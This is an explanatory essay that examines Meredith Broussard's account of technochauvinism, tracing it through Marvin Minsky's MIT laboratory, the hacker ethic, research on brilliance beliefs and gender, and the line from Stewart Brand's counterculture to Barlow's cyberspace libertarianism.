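# Meredith Broussard on the history of computing culture: Marvin Minsky, the counterculture and Silicon Valley libertarianism

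## What is Broussard's history of computing meant to show?

Meredith Broussard, an American data journalist who teaches at New York University, writes about computer systems that fail the people who depend on them. Her best-known book, *Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* (MIT Press, 2018), is mostly about present-day software, but its sixth chapter, "People Problems", is a history. In it Broussard traces a common belief, that a computer will do almost any job better than the alternatives, to a small circle of people, including Marvin Minsky and other early artificial intelligence (AI) researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, figures of the 1960s counterculture such as the publisher Stewart Brand, and Silicon Valley libertarians. The counterculture here means the American youth movements that rejected mainstream institutions, including those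 whose members left to found communes.

Broussard recalls in *Investigating AI* (2025), her doctoral thesis at the University of Westminster, that she studied computer science and English literature at college and then worked as a computer scientist in telecommunications, first on the AI of the 1990s and later on internet technology. She left for journalism in 2000, wrote features for a time at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and took up data journalism around 2011. She defines data journalism as "the practice of finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories". In 2013 she got one of the first full-time academic posts in the field.

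Broussard's method is to build software and then report on what happens. For one investigation she revived the expert system, a kind of AI popular in the 1980s in which programmers encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. People originally hoped such programs would replace doctors and lawyers. Broussard's version only laid out data to help a reporter spot a story, and left the conclusions to the reporter. Her second book on AI, *More Than a Glitch* (2023), deals with race, gender and disability. In it she argues that bias is often part of a system's design, though engineers tend to treat a biased result as a temporary fault.

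### Technochauvinism

Broussard coined the word "technochauvinism" for an attitude she kept meeting among technologists. She defines it as "the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions". It is an assumption because technochauvinists choose the computer before comparing it with anything else. Broussard's rule is to use the right tool for the task, and she accepts that this is sometimes a computer.

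Broussard's standard example comes from Philadelphia, where she found that many public schools lacked the books their students needed for the state's standardized tests. The companies that write the most important tests also publish textbooks containing many of the answers, and poor districts cannot afford them. After two decades of school reform and heavy spending on classroom technology, the remedy that worked was "a book in the hands of a child". Districts also have to keep track of the books. Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, highlights Broussard's finding that some districts had bought the right books but lost track of them, so new copies sat unopened in closets.

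In a 2018 Los Angeles Times interview, *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, Broussard offered a contrasting example, One Laptop per Child, a program to get cheap computers to schoolchildren. The organizers found that many rural pupils had no electricity at home, so they responded with a laptop that charged by a hand crank. They gave less thought to the teachers, who often had no technical support and no lesson plans in their own language. Broussard does not oppose computers in schools, but she called portable technology "an add-on, not a substitute". She also confirmed that the "chauvinism" in her word "technochauvinism" is partly about gender, since as a woman of color in the industry she had noticed things that her white male colleagues had not.

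Broussard says technochauvinism usually comes with other beliefs, which she calls "fellow-traveler beliefs". RexLegendi quotes her list in *Sense and nonsene in AI*, a reader's review on the site BookWyrm. The first is "Ayn Randian meritocracy", named after the novelist who held that gifted individuals owe their success to themselves. The second is technolibertarianism, the view that technology should free individuals from government and that the state should leave technology alone. The third is a devotion to free speech that goes as far as denying that online harassment is a problem. The last two are that computers are more objective than people because they reduce questions to mathematics, and that social problems would disappear if the world used more computers and used them properly.

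A person can trust computers without holding any of the first three beliefs. For example, someone can overrate software and still want the government to regulate it. Broussard says only that these beliefs "often" go together, an empirical claim that a survey of engineers could test. If the beliefs do cluster, a shared history is an obvious possible explanation, which is a large part of why her book about software has a chapter about the 1960s.

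The term drew an objection within months. The Technology Liberation Front's blog post *Is it techno-chauvinist anti-humanist to believe in the transformative potential of technology* (2018) responds to the word as used in the *Wall Street Journal*, where it was a label for innovators who neglect human values. The post argues that technology is an extension of our humanity, so it makes no sense to set the two against each other. This mostly fails as a reply to Broussard, because her definition compares one solution with another and does not set machines against people. It does show that her vocabulary is somewhat loose, since by "technological solutions" she nearly always means computers, though a printed book is a technology too.

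### General and narrow AI

Broussard's second distinction, between general and narrow AI, matters as much to the history. General AI is the AI of films, such as a robot butler or a machine that becomes sentient and takes over the government. Narrow AI is what existed when she wrote, mathematical systems that each do a particular task. Her example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat professional players at the board game Go. Its makers trained it on games that people had played, so its moves drew on millions of hours of human effort, and it could only play Go. She calls general AI "what we want" and narrow AI "what we have". She thinks the shared name does damage. Even to her, a phrase like "machine learning" suggests a mind inside the computer, and the public ends up expecting a statistical tool to behave like the AI in films.

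Broussard writes that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI. But the philosopher John Haugeland coined that name for symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. Symbolic AI is a method, and researchers can drop it while keeping general AI as a goal, as companies now do when they pursue human-level systems with neural networks, which learn from data. Broussard's division of AI into general and narrow also leaves out systems that fit neither category. The industry's own term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and such a system need not be sentient. A chatbot that translates, drafts contracts and writes code also falls between her categories, because it does more than one particular task but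 isn't like the robots in films.

Broussard has since applied the same view to chatbots. In October 2024 she gave the text of her book to NotebookLM, a Google product that summarizes documents, and asked for a summary of each chapter. In one of the book's anecdotes, kindergartners count the pockets in their classroom every week and usually get the total a little wrong. NotebookLM turned this into children collecting pocket money. Broussard's explanation is that such a model picks the most likely next word, and "money" follows "pocket" far more often than "data" does. This is plausible, but her evidence was Google Trends, which measures what people search for, not what a model learned from. One mistake by a 2024 model is also weak evidence about later models. The thesis reprints all the NotebookLM summaries, including the one of "People Problems", and a hasty reader could easily mistake Google's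 text for Broussard's.

### The argument of "People Problems"

"People Problems" is in the second of the book's three parts, "When Computers Don't Work", between the chapter on Philadelphia's textbooks and an introduction to machine learning. The textbook investigation had left Broussard wondering why schools were spending so much on technology when they already had something cheap that worked, and she answers with the history in "People Problems".

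Broussard says in her introduction that the chapter will show how "the dreams and goals of specific individuals" shaped scientific knowledge, culture, business rhetoric and even law "through deliberate choices". Her example is the absence of national territories on the internet. She writes that many of the people who made the internet believed they could create a new world there beyond government, much as they had tried and failed to do in communes.

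Broussard tells all this as a story, with Minsky as its main character, and does not number its parts. As an argument it comes to five claims:

1. A small group of similar people set the agenda of AI.
2. The members of this group shared certain beliefs and habits.
3. These beliefs and habits passed to Silicon Valley through people, money and media.
4. Engineers and lawmakers built them into products and law.
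5. Technochauvinism is therefore a product of history and not a fact about computers.

Broussard makes the first two claims together, and forcefully, in another passage that RexLegendi quotes. She describes "a small, elite group of men who tend to overestimate their mathematical abilities". She says they have shut out women and people of color, want to make science fiction real, and do not think that social rules apply to them. She adds that they have received plenty of government money and have adopted the rhetoric of "far-right libertarian anarcho-capitalists", who would replace the state with private markets. This polemical summary treats several generations as one group. It says that the exclusion has gone on "for centuries", which cannot be true of any group of AI researchers. Testing the summary requires asking which people had which of these traits, and when.

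In Heath's reading of the chapter, people outside the laboratory listened to this group partly because the public expects an expert in one thing to be an expert in everything. Broussard also points to the cult of genius, which excuses bad manners in brilliant men and discourages people who do not look the part. Elsewhere in the book she describes what she calls "positive asymmetry": people in tech culture pass on good news about a new technology and shun those who criticize it. Together these attitudes would let a mistaken idea survive for a long time among clever people.

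The third claim is the most important, and Broussard has made it in weaker and stronger forms. In her introduction, she writes that the counterculture played an "enormous role" in forming beliefs about the internet. She told the Los Angeles Times that the technolibertarian politics of Silicon Valley "derives from the communalists", who carried their ideology into cyberspace after the communes failed. The weaker claim requires only that the counterculture had some influence, while the stronger one requires that Silicon Valley's politics came from the communalists. Finding the same opinion in both groups would not be enough to show this, since people can come to dislike government for many reasons.

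The American Library Association's review, *Artificial Unintelligence*, similarly treats the chapter as a story of inheritance. In its account, the early technologists misjudged social problems because they were "conditioned" by the communalism of the 1960s and by the technolibertarianism of Brand and the investor Peter Thiel. But Thiel was born in 1967, so he cannot have conditioned anyone who was working on AI in that decade. If the inheritance is real, it ran from the researchers and the communes to Thiel.

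For the fourth claim, Broussard relies on a principle she states elsewhere in the book: "Computer systems are proxies for the people who made them." It is hard to dispute that people decide what a program will count and what it will ignore, and that their decisions stay in the program. But whether a given product or statute reflects the outlook of this particular group has to be shown case by case.

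The fifth claim does not follow from the other four, because a belief with disreputable origins may still be correct. Broussard's evidence that computers are often the worse choice comes from her other chapters, including her accounts of the textbooks and of the self-driving car that nearly killed her in a parking lot in 2007. She uses the history to explain why so many people assumed otherwise without checking. A rival explanation is that people came to trust computers because computers kept working. If that accounts for most of the public's faith in them, Minsky's circle accounts for less of it. Altschuler (2018), in *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, a review for the *Inquirer*, does not put it in those terms, but one of his complaints points toward this explanation. He accepts that all data are "socially constructed" and agrees that people should stop fetishizing technology,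 but he finds Broussard's hostility to technochauvinists often "over the top" and thinks she would have persuaded more readers had she examined the benefits of digital technology.

### Reception

The Society for the History of Technology (2019) awarded the book the Sally Hacker Prize, which goes to scholarship that reaches a broad audience. The judges called it "a model for how to integrate the history of technology with current concerns". Their citation focuses on AI's repeated failure to deliver what was promised, the human labor behind supposedly automatic systems, and racist algorithms. It mentions neither Minsky nor the counterculture, so the prize supports the book's use of history in general, but not specifically the lineage traced in chapter 6.

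Even so, Broussard says that audiences always asked more questions about that chapter, "People Problems", than about the rest of the book. She reports giving more than 200 talks and interviews in six years. Wondering why the chapter drew so many questions led her further into the history of science and eventually toward *More Than a Glitch*. She also discussed the founders of AI and their ideologies in *Coded Bias*, an Emmy-nominated 2020 documentary about discrimination by algorithms, which brought the idea to viewers unlikely to read a university press book. According to *AI expert Meredith Broussard*, the Social Science Research Council's notice of her *Guardian* interview about *More Than a Glitch*, the newspaper introduced her by mentioning the film and the word she had coined.

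The term "technochauvinism" has spread further than any other part of Broussard's account. Jennifer Cobbe used it as the title of a 2022 report for the French university Sciences Po, and by the time Broussard finished her thesis in April 2025, Google Scholar listed 375 scholarly publications that used it. Those publications may not share her view of the history, since a scholar can find the term useful for describing a school district's spending without having an opinion about the people at MIT in the 1960s.

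## What does she say about Marvin Minsky and the early AI researchers at MIT?

In her thesis, Broussard introduces Minsky as the man "commonly known as the father of artificial intelligence". She told The Verge in May 2018 that mainstream beliefs about technology owe a great deal to "the utopian visions of a very small and homogenous group of people" like Minsky, but added in the same answer that she doesn't think executives have utopia in mind when making decisions about technology. So on her account, people can adopt the group's assumption that the computer is better without sharing its utopian vision.

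Minsky trained as a mathematician at Harvard and Princeton. According to the Academy of Achievement, he joined MIT in 1958, when a Harvard fellowship ended, and stayed on its faculty for the rest of his life. He and John McCarthy started a small research group there that became a separate laboratory only in 1970, though the Academy credits Minsky with founding the AI laboratory in his first year. He had more ways to reach people outside his field than most professors. His students included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he advised Stanley Kubrick on the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Discover counts the novelist Isaac Asimov among those he influenced.

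Reviewers describe the chapter as being about people who loved audacious ideas. Clem Guthro, in a review of *Artificial Unintelligence* published by the American Library Association, writes that Broussard wants readers to appreciate innovation without taking "insane ideas" seriously. In *Book Review*, on a City University of New York site, a student found both praise and harsh criticism in the chapter, and called bold innovation and disregard for order "two sides of the same coin".

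Minsky told a story of this kind in a 1990 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. His laboratory was struggling to make a computer recognize toy blocks through a camera. He decided that everybody must be on the wrong track and put a freshman, Gerald Sussman, in charge for a summer. Sussman "didn't do worse than the others", Minsky said, and later became a professor. When people retold the story, they turned the freshman into a graduate student, which Minsky took as a sign of how conservative people are. Minsky's disregard for rank gave Sussman his chance, but it also let Minsky suppose that a newcomer might solve a problem in one summer that took the field decades.

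### Who decided what intelligence was?

In the PBS transcript of the documentary *Coded Bias*, Broussard dates the start of AI to a 1956 meeting at the Dartmouth College mathematics department. She says that perhaps 100 people in the world were working on AI at the time, and that those at the meeting "got to decide what the field was". In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she said that a small, homogeneous group had decided what intelligence was, and therefore what computational intelligence was, and "they were wrong about it in a lot of ways".

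The meeting grew out of a 1955 funding proposal, in which McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". He wrote it with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, and they asked for money for ten men to work together for two months. Jansen's *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* quotes their central conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the name was a marketing term from the start, because the four needed a label that would cover their diverse problems and appeal to a funder.

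Bender's reading supports Broussard's point that four men chose the name everyone else later worked under, but it weakens her claim that they settled what intelligence was. If they needed a label to group their problems, they probably had no single definition of intelligence to impose. None of them was at MIT when they wrote the proposal. McCarthy was at Dartmouth, Minsky at Harvard, Rochester at IBM and Shannon at Bell Labs.

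Minsky gave the best evidence that the early researchers misjudged intelligence. He told WGBH that AI had a "backwards regression", in which researchers began with what people admire as expertise and then struggled to work down to what a child can do. Around 1960 his student James Slagle wrote a program with about 100 rules to solve symbolic integrals, a standard exercise in first-year calculus. Some rules suggested a step in the calculus or the algebra, and others, which Minsky called "rules of fear", made the program drop an approach when the expressions grew too complicated. The program got an A on an MIT exam, though only in that part of the course. Another student then tried algebra problems written in English, where the algebra was easy but the words had too many meanings.

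Minsky concluded that "the things that people think are hard are actually rather easy", and that the things people think are easy are hard. He estimated that a beginner at chess has to know about 100 rules, while someone talking to a small child may have to know 100,000 things. He said that machines in 1990 still could not learn a language, recognize faces, walk or get dressed as a child does.

This concedes much of what Broussard alleges, but Minsky explained the mistake differently. He thought that an expert's skill usually needs one way of representing the world, whereas ordinary life needs perhaps twenty at once, and that his colleagues had become "addicted" to the easier case. Broussard's explanation is that the group was too alike. It would be more convincing if people unlike them had seen the difficulty at the time and been ignored, and at least one did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus,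 who taught at MIT, argued in a 1965 paper that much human skill does not consist of following rules, and the AI researchers there mostly shunned him. But Dreyfus was also a white man, and he differed from them in his discipline. His case therefore suggests that the group suffered from being all mathematicians and engineers, though it may also have lost something by being all men.

Minsky's public forecasts were bolder than his later reflections. In his 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which meant by the 1990s. By his own account in 1990, machines still lacked the child's abilities. They have since learned to talk and to recognize faces, but well after his deadline. Minsky never gave up the aim. In his review of *Artificial Unintelligence* for *Times Higher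 Education*, John Gilbey recalls that in Silicon Valley in 2009 he heard Minsky, by then in his early eighties, argue for general AI. On the same occasion Larry Page of Google promoted narrow systems built on large amounts of data.

### The hackers and the government's money

One trait RexLegendi copied out from Broussard's book is that these men "don't believe that social norms or rules apply to them". At MIT this fits the hackers best. In the 1960s the word meant programmers who explored computers for pleasure, often at night when the machines were free. The journalist Steven Levy summed up their values in *Hackers* (1984) as a "hacker ethic", which held that access to computers should be unlimited, information should be free, and people should distrust authority. Hackers were to judge one another by their programs and ignore "bogus criteria" such as degrees, age, race or position.

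They did apply this to age. Levy tells of a twelve-year-old, Peter Deutsch, whom they accepted because he could program. But Levy, who liked the hackers, also wrote that they never had a star woman programmer and that no one knew why.

One of his stories suggests part of a reason. Stewart Nelson was a hacker whom Minsky praised to WGBH for a program that solved a tiling puzzle by trying every possibility. Nelson thought the laboratory's PDP-1 computer would be better with an extra instruction, so he and his friends rewired it one night. The next day Margaret Hamilton, who later led the programming of the Apollo spacecraft's onboard computers, found that her weather program no longer worked. The hackers had improved a shared machine by their own standards without asking the people who depended on it. The anecdote closely fits Broussard's picture, but it is a single incident, and the change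 would also have broken a man's program.

Broussard's list also mentions "unused piles of government money sitting around". In 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) gave MIT about $2 million for Project MAC, a program to let many people share one computer, and Minsky's group became part of it. ARPA's managers preferred to back talented people and leave them alone, which let hackers who distrusted authority work with military funding.

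This freedom lasted about a decade. Congress decided in 1969 that the Defense Department should pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and in the 1970s ARPA began to ask AI researchers for practical results. Broussard's phrase describes the 1960s quite well, but not the years that followed. ARPA also funded AI at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, so generous funding alone cannot explain anything peculiar to MIT.

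### How "genius" narrows a field

Broussard begins her explanation of why such a group stays small and similar with mathematics. In Heath's summary, the culture promotes "genius" over hard work. In a passage readers posted on Goodreads' *Artificial Unintelligence Quotes*, Broussard writes that technical disciplines "pardon a whole host of antisocial behaviors" in people they regard as geniuses. The public also takes such people for experts in everything, so social skills count for little and those who do not fit in leave. Heath calls this "diversity dropout". Those who remain have similar life experiences, so they fail to notice when a technical solution will not suit others, and no one around them points it out.

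Heath names Alan Turing beside Minsky as a personality whose fame affected how people view expertise. Turing, a British mathematician, proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as intelligent if its typed conversation passed for a person's. He died in 1954, before the Dartmouth meeting, so he belongs in this history as a model of the solitary genius rather than a member of the circle. He is also a poor example of a genius whom society excuses, because a British court convicted him in 1952 for a relationship with another man.

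Minsky seems to fit Broussard's description of overreach better. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, by Horgan, describes a 1993 visit on which Minsky called consciousness a "trivial" problem that he had already solved. Minsky also ranked Freud's theory of the mind as the best "next to mine". Three years earlier he had told WGBH that all of philosophy "is simply bad psychology". But Minsky had worked on theories of the brain since his doctorate, so the mind was his own subject. His opinions on schools or politics would be a better test of whether he misapplied his expertise.

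Psychologists have tested the link between belief in genius and the exclusion of women. In the best-known study, published in *Science* in 2015, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in 30 disciplines across the United States how far success in their field depends on a talent that no one can teach. *STEM/Non-STEM Divide Structures Undergraduate Beliefs About Gender and Talent in Academia* recounts that the disciplines with the fewest women were those whose members believed most strongly in such talent. Leslie's team reasoned that these beliefs harm women when combined with a stereotype that men are more often brilliant.

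The survey had 1,820 respondents, according to *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers*. Leslie's team compared their idea with three others: that women are scarcer in fields with longer hours, more selective admission, or work that is more about systems than people. Belief in brilliance predicted the share of women better than any of these. It also predicted the share of African Americans, which is relevant because Broussard's claim covers people of color too.

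In *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015) later reported the same pattern among laypeople. In *Factors Influencing High School Students' Interest in pSTEM*, the correlation across 21 fields between how much brilliance students thought a field required and the percentage of its doctorates going to women was −0.598, so about 36% of the variation in that percentage goes along with the belief. University students seem to hold the belief less strongly. Most of those in *Beliefs in "Brilliance" and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students* rejected statements about brilliance, although physics and mathematics still scored highest. The professors in the 2015 survey had tended to agree with such statements, but the two surveys defined success differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

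The critics' two main complaints were about the sample and mathematical ability. A mathematician quoted on an American Mathematical Society blog welcomed the result but cautioned that it came from a single study with a low response rate. Leslie's team had measured each field's selectivity partly by applicants' scores on the Graduate Record Examinations, which have two verbal parts and one quantitative part. Scott Alexander argued on his blog Slate Star Codex that averaging the three makes mathematical departments look less able than they are, so much so that computer scientists came out lowest of all. He wanted the quantitative score considered separately.

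The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn made a similar argument in *Science* and found that belief in brilliance no longer predicted the gender gap once they accounted for mathematics and verbal scores. Cimpian and Leslie replied that the variables in that analysis overlapped too much to separate their effects, and that the belief still mattered in analyses that avoided the problem. Data on 30 fields will probably not settle this, because the fields that demand the most mathematics often prize brilliance too.

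In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,680 people. They found that people estimate the proportion of women in an occupation quite accurately. They then showed participants invented job advertisements that stressed either brilliance ("high IQ") or dedication ("strong work ethic"). In two of the studies, they also stated how many men and women worked there. The proportion of women affected people's interest more than the message about ability did, especially among women. Women preferred workplaces with more women even when the advertisement asked for brilliance.

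Broussard's own experience fits this result at least as well as it fits her theory. She told Harvard Magazine that when she arrived at Harvard in 1991, she was one of six undergraduate women studying computer science. She knew two of the others and never met the other three. As a Black woman, she saw no one like herself ahead of her, and she left for an English degree. Her experience can be explained without anyone believing in genius. If Lourenco and colleagues are right, a field that begins with almost no women can stay that way after the attitudes that kept them out have faded. The founders' choices would then matter for longer, as Broussard wants to show, but more because so few women were in the field than because of a cult of genius.

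A constant cult of genius also does not easily explain why women's share of computing changed. Pew Research Center figures cited by Harvard Magazine show that women's share of American computing jobs fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 25 percent around 2021. Over much the same period, the number of women in Harvard's program grew from six to about 190, or 38 percent of the students. In another passage on Goodreads, Broussard writes that women "were also edged out" as computing became a highly paid profession, and that this was deliberate. This second explanation accounts better for the fall, because money and status can drive women out of a trade whether or not people there talk about genius.

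The clearest example of the last step, in which a uniform group overlooks people unlike its own members, is recent. Harvard Magazine retells the opening of *Coded Bias*, in which Joy Buolamwini, a Black doctoral student at MIT, finds that face-recognition software does not detect her face until she puts on a white mask. A developer who looked like Buolamwini would have found this fault on the first day. The example does not show that the habits of Minsky's laboratory caused the fault half a century later, since any all-white team could have made the same mistake.

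### An admirer's account, and the other laboratories

Pamela McCorduck knew many of these men and liked them. She interviewed several AI pioneers for *Machines Who Think* (1979), according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Pamela McCorduck* episode. She returned to them forty years later in a memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019). In its chapter *The Male Gaze*, she calls them "astonishing visionaries" and recalls how their optimism drew her in after the gloom of postwar literature.

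McCorduck also had a feminist reason for her enthusiasm. People had told her that clever women don't find husbands and that her typing speed was the best thing she could offer an employer. She thought a thinking machine would show that it was nonsense to believe only men have first-rate minds. For a long time she also hoped that AI would be free of bigotry. "How wrong I was," she writes, explaining that programs carry the unexamined assumptions of the people who write them. She cites a 2019 New York University study that found women made up 18 percent of authors at leading AI conferences and 10 percent of Google's AI research staff.

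McCorduck therefore agrees with Broussard about the present but remembers the founders quite differently. She is angry at Silicon Valley, whose sexism she calls "a bitter disappointment", and not at the researchers she met in the 1960s and 1970s. Her testimony has some value because she was there, but she was a friend and an author seeking interviews, so she may have seen these men at their best. A woman who worked under them might have described them differently.

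McCorduck also disputes, in effect, the idea that the founders did not care about society. She says that Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon and Seymour Papert, Minsky's closest colleague at MIT, wanted to free people from poverty and bad schools. Papert is an awkward case for both writers. He cared a great deal about poor children, but his ideas about children learning through computers inspired One Laptop per Child, which Broussard criticizes for neglecting teachers. If technochauvinism explains why his followers turned to computers first, it can exist without the indifference to other people that Broussard describes in her harsher passages.

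Another objection is that one laboratory cannot stand for a field, as the range of people McCorduck covers suggests. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built up AI at Carnegie Mellon, and Minsky himself told WGBH that they and Cliff Shaw had written a program that found a better proof than one by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. Simon had trained as a political scientist, studied how organizations make decisions, and won a Nobel prize in economics, so he hardly fits the picture of a mathematician who knew nothing of society. McCarthy left MIT in 1962 and founded Stanford's laboratory. Arthur Samuel had a program learning checkers at IBM in the 1950s, where he had company funding and worked among engineers who kept regular hours.

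These places were also overwhelmingly male, so Broussard's claim about a small group of similar people largely holds, but the hackers' contempt for rules is harder to find at IBM. Nikita Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, raises a similar doubt about the book's later chapters. She praises the book but thinks Broussard puts "perhaps excessive blame" on a technical elite for wider injustices, citing the suggestion that Silicon Valley's drug culture fueled the national opioid crisis. The MIT laboratory was famous, well funded and good at attracting journalists, so historians can easily attribute to it alone habits and errors that its lesser-known rivals shared.

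## How does she connect the counterculture to Silicon Valley libertarianism?

Broussard's introduction moves from the communes to the internet in a single sentence that names nobody. In the review *Artificial Unintelligence*, Clem Guthro names Stewart Brand and Peter Thiel, and says that their technolibertarianism ranks free speech and individuality above government and the social good. John Perry Barlow, who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, made the best-known statement of the belief they share.

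Other writers had traced much of this history before Broussard. Fred Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford, followed Brand's circle from the communes to the technology magazine *Wired*. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster, had already described the politics that came out of it in a 1995 essay, *The Californian Ideology*. Broussard extends the history back to Minsky's laboratory and forward to Thiel, and these additions have the least evidence behind them.

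### The communes and the catalog

In 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they felt the authorities treated them as data. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), Turner asks how computers had become symbols of personal freedom by the 1990s. He divides the counterculture into two wings. One organized political parties and marched against the Vietnam War. The other, which he calls the New Communalists, gave up on politics and looked to technology and changed consciousness to remake society. Turner writes that tens of thousands of young people set out to establish communes between 1967 and 1970. In an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, he said that three quarters of a million Americans went back to the land between 1966 and 1973, a much larger figure that presumably includes many who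 never founded a commune.

Broussard does not always observe this division. She did when she told the Los Angeles Times that technolibertarian politics derives from "the communalists", the wing of the movement that fits her argument. But when she credits the 1960s counterculture as a whole, she includes people who wanted the government to do more for the poor and for Black Americans.

Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for commune dwellers who wanted to know where to buy a windmill, how to keep bees and, according to UNLV's *Thing Makers, Tool Freaks and Prototypers*, where to "lay hands on a computer". The catalog listed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes beside Hewlett-Packard calculators and the works of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

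The statement of purpose in the Whole Earth Catalog (1970) opens with "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Brand then complained about power exercised from a distance, "as via government, big business, formal education, church", and welcomed individuals' growing "personal power" to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. Libertarians have seen their own ideas in this. *We Are as Gods*, published in Reason, the leading American libertarian magazine, claims that the magazine and the catalog pointed toward the same future of empowered individuals. But Brand listed big business right after government among the failures, and nothing in the passage calls for free markets. The passage supports Broussard on individualism and distrust of government, but the capitalism must have come from elsewhere.

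Most of the communes collapsed within a few years. Turner (2017), in *Don't Be Evil*, blames their refusal to have rules. Without explicit procedures for sharing work and resources, charismatic men took charge while women had the babies and put bleach in the water to keep people from getting sick. He calls many communes among the most racially segregated and authoritarian places he has studied. This history supports Broussard's criticism of technologists, who she says think social rules do not apply to them. When the communes tried to do without such rules, the people with the least power suffered most.

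### Brand among the hackers

In December 1968 Brand ran a video camera for a demonstration in which Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, showed 3,000 colleagues the mouse and on-screen text editing. Engelbart's group had Defense Department money, and some of its members also tried LSD and visited communes. Brand called his part in the event "just a gig", but Turner shows that he kept introducing the engineers to the commune builders. Alan Kay, who designed a forerunner of the laptop, thought of the catalog as a printed version of what the internet would become, and bought every book in Brand's store for the library at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto.

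In 1972 Brand wrote an article for *Rolling Stone* about programmers playing the game *Spacewar* at Stanford's AI laboratory. He told readers that computers were coming to the people and called this good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics". Broussard can connect the article to MIT through the game, which hackers there had written a decade earlier. Brand admired in these programmers much of what Steven Levy later called the hacker ethic. After Levy's book came out in 1984, Brand helped organize a conference for hackers, where he said that "information wants to be free". People tend to forget that he also said it wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable.

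Brand's direct link to MIT came later still, in 1986, when he spent three months at its new Media Lab, where Minsky also worked. He published a book about the lab the following year. Its director, Nicholas Negroponte, became an early investor in *Wired* and then started One Laptop per Child, which Broussard criticizes. Negroponte is probably the best single person for her argument, since he connects MIT, the Californian magazine and a computer meant to do the work of a school. The dates are a difficulty, though, because AI was already thirty years old by 1986. The communes cannot have formed the beliefs of the men who founded it, but the two groups found that they liked each other.

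Brand made a larger claim in *Time* in 1995, under the headline "We Owe It All to the Hippies". Turner calls this a myth with "several grains of truth". Small computers, keyboards and the feeling of having a machine to oneself all existed by 1972, and Kay had found models for his work in a 1963 MIT dissertation and in Seymour Papert's programming language for children. According to Turner, Brand's circle mostly changed what people thought computers were for. This more limited claim is enough to support Broussard's argument, because technochauvinism is a belief about what computers are for.

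Turner's division of the counterculture is less clear-cut than it seems. Lee Felsenstein had taken part in the Berkeley Free Speech Movement and written for an underground newspaper, and he used the catalog as a guide when he designed a public computer terminal. In 1975 he helped create the Homebrew Computer Club, from which Apple emerged. So an activist from the political wing was involved early in the personal computer industry, and he wanted computers to help people share skills with their neighbors. Even in the Bay Area, a countercultural love of computers did not necessarily lead to libertarianism.

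### A world beyond government

In 1985 Brand co-founded the WELL, an online discussion service, and Barlow became one of its prominent members. Barlow was a Wyoming rancher as well as a lyricist, and had worked on Dick Cheney's 1978 campaign for Congress, so his dislike of the federal government had sources outside the counterculture. In 1990 he helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

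Barlow (1996) dated *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* February 8, 1996, the day President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. He told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," because they had no moral right to rule the internet and no means of enforcement that its users needed to fear. In a covering note the next day, he complained that a swear word could bring a $250,000 fine. His need to protest suggests that users did have enforcement to fear.

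This belief is behind Broussard's claim that the internet has no national territories because of its makers' politics.

The first part is no longer true in any strong sense. Barlow named China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States as countries building "guard posts" against the internet, and predicted that the posts would soon fail. China still filters foreign traffic where the cables enter the country, and most people there use Chinese services instead of Google or Facebook. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its users were, but experts advising the court estimated that it could locate about 70 percent of those in France from their internet addresses. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month.

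Barlow conceded in the declaration itself that people online still consented to government "over our bodies", and this was its weak point. States can imprison people, and companies have offices and bank accounts. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two American law professors, based their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) on this point, arguing that states rule the network through the local firms and equipment it depends on. Barlow seems to have softened later. When asked in 2004 about the declaration's optimism, he said that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

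The engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s worked largely on Defense Department money and were trying to connect networks that worked differently. Routers do forward data by network address regardless of national borders, but designing the protocols that way required no theory of government. In 1985 the engineers' colleagues added country endings such as .uk and .us to the naming system, which suggests they weren't trying to create a world without nations.

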